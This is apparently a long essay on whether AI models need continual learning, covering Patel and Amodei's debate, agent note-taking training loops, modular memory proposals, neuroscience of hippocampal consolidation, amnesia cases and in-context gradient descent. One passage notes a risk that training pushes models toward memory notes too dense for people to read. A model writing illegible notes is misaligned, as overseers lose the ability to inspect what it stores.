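Sutskever's view of what AI companies should build fits this diagnosis. In November 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and Transformer reports that he agreed with Patel about continual learning. He pointed out that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning instead. He therefore suggested that a superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows fairly little when released. It would learn to be a programmer or a doctor through trial and error as part of its deployment.

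If Sutskever is right, a test of what a system knows at release measures the wrong thing, because two systems with equal scores could differ widely in ability after six months in the same job. A model with frozen weights would also fit his description if it could master a profession from its context and notes. A company can release a beginner only if customers will accept one, which is easier to imagine for an apprentice programmer than for a doctor.

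### A codebase as ready-made memory

Programming is the obvious counterexample to Patel's argument, since AI has become very useful there without lasting changes to its weights. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that a new engineer may need months to understand a company's codebase, while a coding agent can read it into its context and start work within minutes. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the codebase is a written record of the work, which staff build up anyway, and most jobs have nothing like it.

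Patel's own December essay suggests that other offices also have written records an AI could learn from. He says a human-like AI could read all the internal messages and documents in a firm's Slack and Drive in minutes. But with a codebase, an agent can also run the program to check whether it has understood. Old messages record what people decided, often without the reasons, and an agent can't run them to check its understanding.

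Patel also points out that a customer can now start a piece of software with one company's agent and finish it with another's without losing anything. Once models learn from use, he expects switching to be like dismissing an employee with months of experience. Even now, though, experience accumulates in a software project's code and notes, and the new agent can read both.

The strength of Patel's argument depends on what an employee learns. Notes can hold facts, such as which client hates telephone calls, and a few examples can convey some preferences, such as a prose style, so neither gives the argument much support. It needs tacit skill and judgement. An experienced editor can feel that an interview is dragging before being able to say why, and no list of rules would teach this. But models learn from examples as well as from rules, so the argument needs more than the fact that experts cannot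 explain what they know. The biologist's laboratory could save 50 labelled slides and show them to a model every morning. Patel's case is most convincing for judgement that comes from months of varied experience, which is too much to reload each day and too subtle to summarize.

One such ability per job would be enough to keep a person employed, but not necessarily in the same job. Mowshowitz expects firms to build their work around what models can do and to stop looking for an AI that fits a "human-shaped" hole. A sponsor's message published with *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) says that whenever Patel's editor posts a rough cut, an AI bot finds the exact moments in the transcript that Patel's notes refer to. This small example comes from an advertisement, and a person still does the editing, but it shows how a firm can hand over part of a job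 without first finding an AI that can learn all of it.

### What Patel changed his mind about

In November 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected superintelligence by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought it was the better part of a decade away. He changed his forecast because AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, even though he thought it couldn't ask powerful questions or open up new fields. He thinks AI research also rewards persistence and recombining known ideas, and that it has clear measures of success, such as how well a model predicts text its developers kept out of its training data.

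This reverses part of his December essay. In it, he mocked the hope that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build a human-like learner, calling it "super implausible". He now expects something very like that, so he no longer sees the missing ability as a reason to expect a long wait.

He still makes the complaint about usefulness. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published eleven days later, he said that the lack of basic learning abilities does impair the models' productivity, and that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". This is one employer's judgment, made without a trial in which a model had good notes, saved examples and six months on the job. But he has spent a long time trying to automate this work.

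## The case that broad training and long context are enough

Amodei answered Patel's complaint about the video editor in their February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel asked when a model would pick up on the job what his editors know after six months. Amodei replied that a capable enough model could learn most of it by going through earlier interviews and the history of edits, reading what people wrote about the show online, and questioning Patel and his staff. He thought unreliable computer use was one of the main obstacles.

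Amodei thinks that training on a huge range of tasks leaves little to learn on the job, and that learning in context supplies much of the rest. Together the two "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He added that he did not know for sure and that there might be gaps, but that the two would at least cover a large fraction of the distance.

### What training already covers

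Amodei thinks the breadth of models' knowledge might by itself make them better than people at everything. A trained model already knows more than he does about samurai, baseball and low-pass filters. He doesn't expect developers to teach every skill separately. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and handled other kinds of text poorly. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web, and Amodei remembers models of that period continuing a list of house sizes and prices, which amounted to a rough linear regression that nobody had taught them to do. He thinks reinforcement learning is now broadening in the same way, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. If so, developers are using the practice environments that puzzled Patel to produce general skill, as they used web pages before.

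Patel describes the most ambitious version of this bet, in which a model with enough such training, dropped into Texas politics in 1948, would give Lyndon Johnson better advice on winning his Senate seat than Johnson could give himself. Patel regards whether this would happen as an open empirical question. Amodei is nearly certain that models will reach this level, but has a little doubt about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Results so far are uneven. Pathways AI reports that even within software engineering, models' judgement is worse than an intern's in many areas.

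Amodei also argues from history. People once said that language models could handle syntax but not meaning, and later that they could not reason, but models overcame both limits as training grew. He suspects that continual learning "might not be a barrier at all", though he allows that it may be a real one. This history is encouraging, but reasoning improved after developers added a new stage of reinforcement learning, so overcoming a barrier may still require a new method.

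Progress in computer use partly tests Amodei's answer about the editor. By the time of the interview, the best scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on a later version, OSWorld 2.1, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Patel still said late in the year that GPT-6 could not edit his videos, which suggests that something besides computer use was missing. No amount of general training can teach a model what a particular manager likes. In Amodei's answer, the model collects such details after it starts the job, so it needs somewhere to store them.

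### A little weaker and a little short term

Amodei thinks models can learn on the job mainly through the context window, though he described this in-context learning as "a little weaker and a little short term" compared with human on-the-job learning. Earlier in the interview, he discussed why models need trillions of tokens of training when no person sees that many words. He suggested that pre-training falls somewhere between evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime, while in-context learning falls between people's long-term and short-term learning. This would explain why a model needs so much training data but can then learn quickly from its context. It would also mean that in-context learning falls short of human long-term learning, which is what Patel's editors do.

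Amodei estimated that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, far less than the six months Patel was asking about. Amodei's remedy is a longer context, which he calls an engineering problem of training on longer texts and finding room for the KV cache when serving users. Patel said that people already notice models getting worse as their contexts fill up. Amodei suggested that this may happen when a company trains a model on shorter contexts than it sells. Patel later argued that if training on short contexts does not carry over to long ones, it is hard to be confident that training on short office tasks will carry over to building a business. Claude Fable 5.2, the flagship of Amodei's own company, still has a window of a million tokens, the figure he used nine months earlier. This doesn't refute him, since an engineering problem can be well understood and still expensive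 to solve.

In-context learning may also be more than "a little" weaker. A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* pointed out that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context, but cannot learn to play like the best humans from the amount of data they use. On this view, a model with a full context mostly looks things up, using skills it already had. The post's author replied that Claude can play a newly invented game after reading its rules and some examples, and could improve by writing down its mistakes for the next session. That is real learning, but it is far from mastery, and the author gave no example of notes leading to mastery. Amodei can still be right about jobs that combine familiar skills with new facts, but Byrnes's argument about new sciences applies to other jobs.

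Amodei's evidence comes from programming, where he rarely hears users complain that the model hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel countered with a 2025 study of experienced developers working on code they knew well, who felt faster with AI but got about 20% less done. Accumulated knowledge should matter most in that setting. But the models have changed since the study. In February, Amodei put the overall speed-up from coding models at 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that by August Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and collaborating on more than 90%. So a model can do very valuable work without a year's experience at the company, at least where the work leaves good records.

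### Training a model to write its own notes

*Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes a design based on this position. The post assumes that nobody finds a good way to update a deployed model's weights, and argues that context and notes can replace such updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model writes two kinds of text. Short "memories", such as the fact that a company prefers German, stay in the context window in every later session. "Documentation" can be much longer, and the model reads it from disk when needed.

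Notes have worked poorly so far, the author suspects, because they are hard to write. A model has to tell what it learned in this session from what it knew already, and guess how a fresh copy will understand a note, all in as few tokens as possible. Training usually scores a model as soon as it finishes a task, so it gains nothing by leaving good notes. The author proposes to delay the score:

1. A model attempts a task and then writes memories and documentation, whether it succeeded or failed.
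2. A fresh copy receives the notes and another task. About 89% of the time this is similar work, 10% of the time it is unrelated, and 1% of the time it is the same task again.
3. That copy can correct, shorten or delete the notes before handing them on, and the chain can continue through several more copies.
4. The developers score all the attempts together, subtract a penalty for long memories, and update the weights by reinforcement learning.

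In symbols, the reward is roughly

$$R = f(r_1, \dots, r_n) - g(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n, C),$$

where $r_i$ is the score of copy $i$, $\ell_i$ is the length of its memories and $C$ is the longest context the model can take. The author leaves $f$ and $g$ open. A note that helps later copies raises $R$, which rewards the model both for writing it and for using it well. The unrelated tasks teach the model to ignore a note that doesn't apply, and the penalty keeps memories from filling the window. All the weight changes happen before release. Once the model is at work, only its notes change.

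The author calls this loop a sketch, and had not run it or searched the literature thoroughly. The proportions of tasks are a guess. The author also acknowledges a risk that training will push models towards notes too dense for people to read.

Other researchers have built parts of it. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains a model's written reflections using the reward from its next attempt, which is the same delayed score. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) comes closest to the whole idea. Its models practised shopping, coding and two kinds of research, and each task depended on information from an earlier context that they could no longer see. They were rewarded only for the tasks, but they learned to save that information in ordinary files and find it again. The mechanism works at this scale, which is far smaller than a year of office work. The files lasted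 for one episode and served one user, and the largest model had nine billion parameters.

If a copy succeeds with 40 notes in front of it, the simple reward doesn't show which of them helped, and the proposal does not address this. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) does so by training a second model to score each step, including every search and every new entry. *CMI-Mem* (2026) has a length penalty like the proposed one, but also penalizes repeated entries and empty ones such as "lifelong learner". *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) trains only the writer, because when writer and reader learn together, a better answer may come from better reading rather than better notes, which would matter when a different model takes over the notes.

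### How well models judge what to write down

Notes can seriously harm an agent's performance when a model alone decides what to keep. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) found that the same procedure could produce a useful set of lessons or one that left the agent up to 69.6 points below its score with no lessons. The paper proposes including or omitting groups of lessons at random on practice tasks, then keeping the groups that raise the success rate. The finding supports the central idea of the training loop, which is to value a note by its effect on later work.

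Newer models do seem to have better judgement about using notes. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes experiments with several generations of Claude, and *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the details. In about 10,000 steps of the game *Pokémon Red*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 files, including one for each battle and each item, and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files, mostly of plans and tested rules that it could not see on the screen, and won four. Fable 5 is a much stronger model anyway, so its notes cannot explain the whole difference. A test with database questions better separates note use from general ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly doubled its score when Anthropic told it to read its notes first and to check its explanations for past errors. Sonnet 5 read its notes first nine times out of ten without that instruction.

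Even so, one false note can ruin a long task. In another run, Claude recorded a landmark on the wrong side of a mountain, fell down the same one-way slope three times, and never reached the next city. Anthropic then ran a process it calls dreaming, in which Claude reviews its notes between sessions. Claude compared the notes with the session logs and corrected the mistake, and with the new notes it got through. Claude could check the notes only because the logs had been kept too.

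### Learning from one release to the next

A company can also pass a model's notes to its successor. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes each new release taking over its predecessor's memories and first compressing them, which should be easier for a model that writes better and already knows more. It argues that if the gap between releases shrank to a day or an hour, this process would be the same as weight-based continual learning.

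A series of models can also learn from use through new weights at each release, even if no single model does. Sullivan describes how developers use today's models to produce synthetic training data and to improve the code that trains the next ones. Gwern, commenting on the proposal, recommends publishing documentation where AI companies will collect it, so that each new model has learned more of it before release.

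Learning through new model releases is slow. By Sullivan's count, Anthropic released a leading model every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days in the second, while OpenAI slowed slightly from 46 days to 51. Many of these were cheaper versions of an existing flagship, and the time between wholly new models hardly changed. A model's knowledge is also out of date by the time it is released. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November with knowledge up to June, so its weights could not include anything that happened at work in July.

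Much of what happens at work will never become training data. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, pointed out that businesses can't allow training on all their internal use of AI and that many individuals don't want it. Patel estimates that serving users takes 30% to 50% of an AI company's computation. He complains that companies throw away what their models encounter while serving users, and he compares the result to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed an internship.

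Shared weights also have to suit every customer. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that repeated retraining improves a model's general picture of the world but not its grasp of its own situation, and so will not fully automate jobs. Notes can supply some of what is missing, and they stay private. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz asked what use learning on the fly is if the model resets every two months. Notes survive a change of model, whereas weights tuned for one firm would need retraining at each release. Another reader of *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects firms to accept this retraining once general progress slows, and to fine-tune a legal model first for one country, then for one law firm, then for one department. Until they do, there is no obvious way to give a model a skill that is specific to one firm and hard to write down.

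### If updating the weights is easier than it looks

Herd agrees that notes might be enough for better-than-human AI, but thinks the camp exaggerates the difficulty of the alternative. He argues that catastrophic forgetting is a problem when a model has to learn many new skills at once, but that modern methods can teach a local copy the few skills one person's work requires without this problem. He suggests fine-tuning such a copy, removing sensitive material from the data, and training the next release on what remains. The firm could then accept a limited amount of forgetting to teach more specialized skills. He admits that the filtering would not work very well, and he described his evidence on forgetting as anecdotal. The post's author asked for a source.

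Amodei's position does not depend on Herd being wrong. He told Patel that Anthropic was working on a single model that learns on the job, and that there was a good chance of success within a year or two. When *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* appeared, no frontier model could learn by updating its weights after release, although recent papers had begun to explore how. Herd's objection is more about what firms will choose, and it leaves open whether frozen models could do the work. A firm with a cheap and safe way to update weights would use it wherever it worked better than a folder of notes, even if the notes were good enough.

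## The case for combining fast and slow memory, and the evidence from human amnesia

Herd's suggestion that a firm should keep notes and also fine-tune its model now and then is close to what many specialists in continual learning recommend. In October 2025, 23 researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to discuss how large pretrained models had changed their field. In *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, Kanan, Mundt and colleagues list combining two kinds of learning as one promising direction. A model first learns quickly in context. From time to time, further training moves what it has learned into the weights, so that the context does not keep growing.

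The seminar led to a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue that neither updating a model's weights nor learning from context is enough alone. Frequent weight updates cause forgetting and can reduce plasticity, a network's ability to go on learning. A frozen model that relies on a growing context needs more compute and performs worse as the context fills, and it can't adapt to fundamental changes in its data or in what users need.

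### The proposed system, part by part

The system has three main parts. The core model is an ordinary pretrained network that supplies general knowledge, reasoning and tool use. Working memory holds information relevant to the current task, including the user's instructions, retrieved memories and half-finished reasoning. It is small and temporary, like a context window. Long-term memory is stored outside the core model and keeps facts, events and past experience from one session to the next. The core model can also work without it.

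Suppose such a system does an accounts clerk's job and an invoice arrives. The invoice goes into working memory, and the system decides whether to search its long-term memory and how much effort to spend on the search. It finds an entry about this supplier charging twice for delivery, questions the bill, and then decides whether the outcome is worth storing. If it stores the outcome, it will handle the supplier's next invoice better, even though the core model's weights haven't changed.

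Dorovatas and colleagues call this the external regime. In the internal regime, which happens only occasionally, the system has no outside task. It goes back over its stored memories and trains the core model on them, and it also compresses, reorganizes or deletes entries. The aim is to improve the model's general skill, for instance at spotting odd invoices, more than to make it memorize one supplier's habits. They call this step consolidation and leave the training method open. A simple version would use distillation, with the model's own better-informed answers as the target:

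$$\min_{\theta'} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid m, x)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is a task, $m$ the memories relevant to it, $\theta$ the old weights and $\theta'$ the new ones, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the training works, the model answers without the memories roughly as it used to answer with them. Since the weights change rarely, there are fewer chances to damage them. Dorovatas and colleagues accept that this only reduces the risk of forgetting.

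They also compare three forms the long-term memory could take. Plain text takes up a lot of room and generalizes poorly, but the system can delete one entry without changing the rest, and a different model can read it. Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from the original material, are more compact and make similar cases easier to find, but other models usually can't use them. A separate neural network that learns the memories is the most compact form and generalizes best, but forgetting becomes a problem again because new memories change the same weights that store the old ones.

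Nobody has yet shown that the whole design works. It leaves open what to store and when to consolidate, and Dorovatas and colleagues treat how a system could learn to make such decisions as a separate research problem. The results presented at Dagstuhl mostly support the case for fast memory. Rahaf Aljundi of Toyota Motor Europe, one of the paper's lead authors, reported there that in-context learning had done better than both textual memory and fine-tuning. That is a reason to learn in context first, but it doesn't show that moving what was learned into the weights later adds anything.

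Another lead author, Martin Mundt, argued that because knowledge goes out of date, adding it without forgetting any is not a realistic goal. He had studied language models trained on books from a span of 250 years, over which both the language and society changed. In the modular design, outdated text is easy to delete, but outdated weights are hard to correct. If the supplier fixes its billing software a week after consolidation has trained the model to treat its invoices as generally unreliable, someone may have to retrain the model. Consolidation therefore has to be selective as well as infrequent.

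It is also unclear how much of this a useful AI worker needs. Christopher Kanan, one of the seminar's organizers, noted that researchers had long treated continual learning as a prerequisite for AGI, while many people now say that AGI is already here, at least by labour-based definitions. He distinguished the goal of economic automation, for which models need fast and economical updates to stay useful, from that of a human-like artificial mind, which forms memories, consolidates them and reuses them over long periods. The full modular design looks more like a plan for a human-like mind, although its proponents expect agents that run for long periods to need it too.

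### Why the brain learns at two speeds

The design draws on complementary learning systems, a theory of why the brain has both a hippocampus and a neocortex. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) noted that much of what people remember seems to depend on the hippocampus at first and on the neocortex later. They asked why the brain doesn't store this knowledge in the neocortex from the start.

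Their answer came from small artificial networks. One had learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin has wings and can fly. When they taught it that a sparrow is a bird, while continuing to train it on everything else, it also gave the right answers about what sparrows have and can do. The network represented similar animals with overlapping patterns of activity, so what it learned about robins and canaries applied to sparrows too.

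The same overlap caused trouble with penguins, which are birds that swim and don't fly. When McClelland and colleagues trained the network on penguins alone, it learned about them quickly but began to treat other animals, and to some extent even plants, as swimmers that couldn't fly. When they mixed the penguin facts with continued training on the other plants and animals, the network learned more slowly and forgot almost nothing. People have much less of this interference. In one experiment, volunteers learned a list of word pairs such as "locomotive" and "dishtowel", then a second list that paired "locomotive" with "banana". They could still recall more than half of the first list after learning the second. A network given a similar task lost practically all of the first list before it gave any correct answers on the second.

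Giving every item its own separate pattern would prevent the interference, but then knowing about robins would be no help with sparrows. So a network that generalizes well has to learn slowly, and McClelland and colleagues show why with a simple learning rule:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \varepsilon\,(a_i a_j - w_{ij}).$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight between two units, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activities, and $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate. Each experience moves the weight a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards the latest value of $a_i a_j$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the weight reflects only the latest experience. If it is 0.5, an experience keeps about a thousandth of its original influence after ten more experiences, compared with about a third if it is 0.1. With a small $\varepsilon$, the weight therefore averages over many experiences and captures what they have in common, but the network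 learns very little from any single one.

People also need to remember single events, and on this theory they rely on the hippocampus to do so. It stores a compressed version of each experience in a pattern that uses few neurons and overlaps little with others, so it can learn fast without much interference. A fragment of the experience can later bring back the whole pattern. The hippocampus also reactivates its patterns during rest and sleep, and each reactivation slightly changes the connections in the neocortex. Because this replay mixes new memories with other experiences, the neocortex gets the kind of training that let the network learn about penguins without disrupting what it had already learned.

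This also explains why people tend to remember the gist of things. Memories in the hippocampus fade, so one-off details are often lost before they reach the neocortex, while whatever recurs across many experiences has time to get there. An AI clerk designed this way would gradually get better at spotting suspicious invoices, but it should probably keep each supplier's oddities in its external memory.

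Good evidence supports both the replay and the gradual move. After rats had explored a place, groups of neurons in the hippocampus that had fired together during the exploration did so again while the animals rested or slept, but had not done so in sleep beforehand. In two other studies, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of learning something performed no better than chance, while rats that lost it later did much better. Ordinary fading can't explain why the older memory survived better. In people with severe damage, the memory loss can reach back 15 years or more and still spare earlier memories.

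In 1995 there was little direct evidence that the hippocampus reactivates patterns in the neocortex. Researchers have since recorded more of the pathway between the two. NYU Langone Health's *Newfound 'Switchboard' Helps the Brain Form New Memories Without Forgetting Older Ones* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers recorded hundreds of neurons in the hippocampus and a connected part of the neocortex as six mice ran along a track. About a quarter of the cells in one region of the hippocampus acted as a hub, receiving signals in one pattern of activity and sending signals on to the neocortex in another. This may keep the neocortex's map stable while the hippocampus learns. The same cells were active again during sleep.

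Researchers still disagree about how completely memories move from the hippocampus to the neocortex. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* discusses a rival account, multiple trace theory, in which recalling a memory stores another copy of it in the hippocampus, and some memories depend on the hippocampus for life. It also notes that the neocortex can quickly absorb a new memory that fits what the person already understands. If artificial neural networks are similar, a pretrained model might safely learn a new variation on familiar office work much faster than an unfamiliar science.

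### Protecting old memories inside one network

A separate fast store may not be the brain's only defence against forgetting. The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) describes a computer model, published in the journal *Neuron*, that protects old memories within a single network by controlling which connections can change. The model depends on dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives most of its signals. Most artificial networks have no equivalent, since each unit just adds up its inputs.

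*How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026) explains the mechanism. It comes from SyNergy, the Munich research cluster to which one of the model's creators belongs. Each simulated neuron has several branches. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten others, respond to the context by opening some branches to learning and closing the rest. A neuron can then join a new group through one branch while the connections on its other branches keep their old memories. The network could recall a stored pattern from part of it. It also learned to use accompanying sounds to tell apart images that looked the same.

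The Transmitter adds that experiments still need to confirm the mechanism. Part of the idea already has some support. *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) describes a study in which dendrites stored information about the past independently of the rest of the neuron. But the stability that inhibition gives the brain seems to have a drawback. *Inhibitory tone in the dentate gyrus dynamically prioritizes memory flexibility or stability* (Marcos, 2026) reports experiments on part of the hippocampus in mice. With less inhibition during learning, the mice were later better at telling similar experiences apart, but their memories interfered with one another more. With more inhibition, their memories were stable, but they confused similar experiences.

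If the dendrite model is right, one network could learn quickly and still keep most of what it had learned before, provided it could identify the current context. That would weaken the argument that a system needs a separate fast store, and support Sutton's view that new knowledge can go straight into the weights.

### H.M.: intelligence without new memories

Brain damage offers a more direct test of whether intelligence needs lasting memory. In 1953 a surgeon treated a 27-year-old man's epilepsy by removing large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of his brain. Afterwards the man, known as H.M., could no longer form lasting conscious memories of what happened to him. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, reported that his IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation. His arithmetic had improved a good deal,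 and a large set of tests found nothing wrong with his perception, abstract thinking or reasoning.

He scored 67 on a memory scale where the average is 100. He recalled stories and drawings very poorly, even immediately after hearing or seeing them. He scored zero at learning pairs of unrelated words, and practice did not help.

H.M.'s case is strong evidence that a mind can keep its ability to reason after losing the ability to form new memories of this kind. It fits the scoring scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, in which GPT-5 got zero for memory storage but did well on some other abilities. However, an IQ test is taken in one sitting and rarely requires remembering anything from the week before. H.M. could not live independently, and relatives and then a nursing home cared for him for the rest of his life. His epilepsy may have contributed to that. Still, it is hard to see how he could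 have done a job like the clerk's, which depends on months of accumulated detail, without constant help. So his case also supports Patel's view that performing well today is different from being useful over six months.

H.M. could still learn some things. With practice over several days, he got better at tracing a shape that he could see only in a mirror, even though he didn't remember having practised. McClelland and colleagues describe other amnesic patients who learned to read mirror-reversed print, and some who could judge as well as people without amnesia whether new items followed the same hidden rules as a list they had studied. Even people with very severe amnesia can slowly learn facts through repetition, but they often can't use those facts outside the setting in which they learned them.

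This makes H.M. a poor stand-in for a frozen model. He had lost most of his fast memory, but the slow changes in the rest of his brain continued. A frozen model with good notes is almost the opposite, since it can store a new fact at once but its weights never change. Software can also load a model's notes at the start of every session, whereas a person with amnesia may forget that they have a notebook. And H.M. had grown up with a working hippocampus, so his case can show that existing abilities survive without it, but not whether he could have acquired them without it.

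### Children who grew up with amnesia

Some children grow up without a healthy hippocampus. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues described three young people with damage to it on both sides. The damage dated from birth in one case, from age four or earlier in another, and from age nine in the third. All three had severe amnesia for everyday events, yet they went to mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range. On most tests with an average of 100, that range starts at about 80.

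Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues concluded that people need the hippocampus to remember events but not necessarily to learn facts. Tulving and Markowitsch (1998) thought this made good sense. The conclusion rested on only three cases, but later work found more. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) describes relatively good factual knowledge and very poor memory for events as typical of the condition. *Developmental amnesia* (Vargha-Khadem, Salmond and colleagues) compared six children who had lacked oxygen before their first birthday with five who had lacked it between the ages of 6 and 14. Brain scans showed abnormalities on both sides of the brain in both groups, and in a series of 11 patients the memory pattern was similar whatever the age at injury.

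Complementary learning systems theory may still explain how these children learned a great many facts without a healthy fast system. School repeats its material over many years, and according to the theory, the neocortex can learn gradually from repetition. The extent of the damage may also matter. The children's injuries appear to have been confined to the hippocampus, while H.M.'s surgeon also removed tissue around it. McClelland and colleagues had already suggested that these surrounding regions might learn more slowly than the hippocampus but faster than the neocortex.

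The children's cases are evidence against the idea that a system needs a good memory for events to develop broad intelligence. They don't show that intelligence could develop, or keep growing, with fixed weights, because the children's brains kept changing throughout their schooling. In that respect, the cases are consistent with Byrnes's claim that notes can't do everything that years of growing up do.

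The closest human equivalent of a frozen model with notes would be someone whose hippocampus worked normally but whose neocortex had stopped changing. The 1995 theory suggests that this person would remember yesterday's meeting but would struggle to turn a year of meetings into better judgement. That is uncertain, because *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* cites research suggesting that the hippocampus can do some generalizing itself. None of the patients described here had this condition, so their cases don't show how much a fast memory can achieve when the slow one doesn't change.

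## Can learning in context do what changing the weights does?

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proves that a single attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent on examples in its context while the network's own weights stay fixed. Byrnes doubts that a network with fixed weights can stand in for a learning algorithm, but this result shows that it can for one very simple algorithm.

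### Gradient descent inside one layer

Suppose the context holds $N$ examples, each a list of numbers $x_i$ with a target $y_i$, and the task is to predict the target for a new input $x_q$. One way is to fit a small linear model, $y = Wx$, by reducing its squared error:

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|Wx_i - y_i\|^2, \qquad \nabla L(W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top.$$

If $W$ starts at zero, one step of size $\eta$ gives a new matrix $W_1$ and a prediction:

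$$W_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i^\top, \qquad W_1 x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

Linear attention is ordinary attention without the softmax, the step that turns match scores into fractions that sum to 1. Its output is $\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q)$. If the key $k_i$ is the input $x_i$, the query $q$ is $x_q$, and the value $v_i$ is the target $y_i$ multiplied by $\eta/N$, this output equals the prediction above. The layer therefore gives the same answer as a model with weights $W_1$, without explicitly computing $W_1$.

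Suppose there are two examples, the input (1,0) with target 2 and the input (0,1) with target 3, and the task is to predict the target of (1,1). If the step size $\eta$ is 2, equal to the number of examples $N$, then $\eta/N = 1$. Gradient descent gives $W_1 = 2(1,0) + 3(0,1) = (2,3)$, so its prediction is $(2,3)\cdot(1,1) = 5$. In the attention layer, the query (1,1) matches each key with strength 1, so the output is also $2 \times 1 + 3 \times 1 = 5$.

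One step is enough here because the two inputs are at right angles and have length 1. Most problems take more steps, which extra layers can provide. Each layer takes one step and subtracts the part of every target that the step accounts for, and the next layer works on the remainder. A network with $L$ of these layers can therefore take about $L$ steps each time it reads the examples.

This construction shows what suitable weights could do, but training might not find them. Von Oswald and colleagues trained small networks on a stream of random regression problems, each with ten examples. A network with one linear layer ended up with almost the same weights as the construction, apart from their scale, and it made the same errors as gradient descent on inputs larger than any in training. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched an improved version that also adjusts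 the inputs at each step. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single linear layer can do no better than one step of gradient descent on random problems of this kind.

Unlike this construction, real language models use ordinary attention, which would give each of the two equal matches in the example a share of one half and return 2.5 instead of 5. Doubling the values would fix that answer, but the query (2,2) produces the same shares, so the layer would still return 5 when the right answer is 10. In the experiments, one ordinary layer could not match gradient descent, though a layer with two sets of queries and keys came much closer. The construction also needs each input and its target in the same token, whereas in a text they usually arrive separately. A two-layer network learned to copy them into the same token first, but it took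 about ten times as long to train and could then do only one step of gradient descent, because the copying took up one of its layers.

A more important limit is that the steps only change how the model combines features it already has. When von Oswald and colleagues put an ordinary processing layer $m$ before the attention, the network could learn curves as well as straight lines by fitting $W m(x)$ to the examples. Only $W$ adapts to the context, while the features that $m$ extracts were fixed in training. Byrnes cites this work when he concedes that models could imitate what human geniuses do in a minute, and it is consistent with his view that imitating what they do in a century is different.

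The formula for $W_1$ also suggests how in-context learning might last longer. Unlike a KV cache, the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$ takes up the same space however many examples go into it, so a linear layer can add each new example and discard the original. McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2026), in *Lifelong In-Context Learning with Transformers Requires Parametric Forms of Attention*, argue that a model needs layers of this general type, which train a small network inside the model as it reads, to take in a lifetime of context on fixed hardware. They acknowledge that existing versions have too little capacity or need too much computation to update. A model built this way would blur the distinction between learning in context and changing the weights, on which the dispute relies, because its released weights would stay fixed while another set of numbers, doing much the same job, kept changing.

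### A transformer that watched others learn

Regression takes a few steps, but learning to play a game takes many. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tried to get a transformer to pick up a whole course of reinforcement learning by example. They ran an ordinary learning algorithm on thousands of versions of a task and saved everything each run saw, did and received as a reward, from its clumsy beginning to its skilled end. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action $a_t$ from the history so far, $h_{t-1}$, and the current observation, $o_t$:

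$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log p_\theta\big(a^{(n)}_t \mid h^{(n)}_{t-1}, o^{(n)}_t\big),$$

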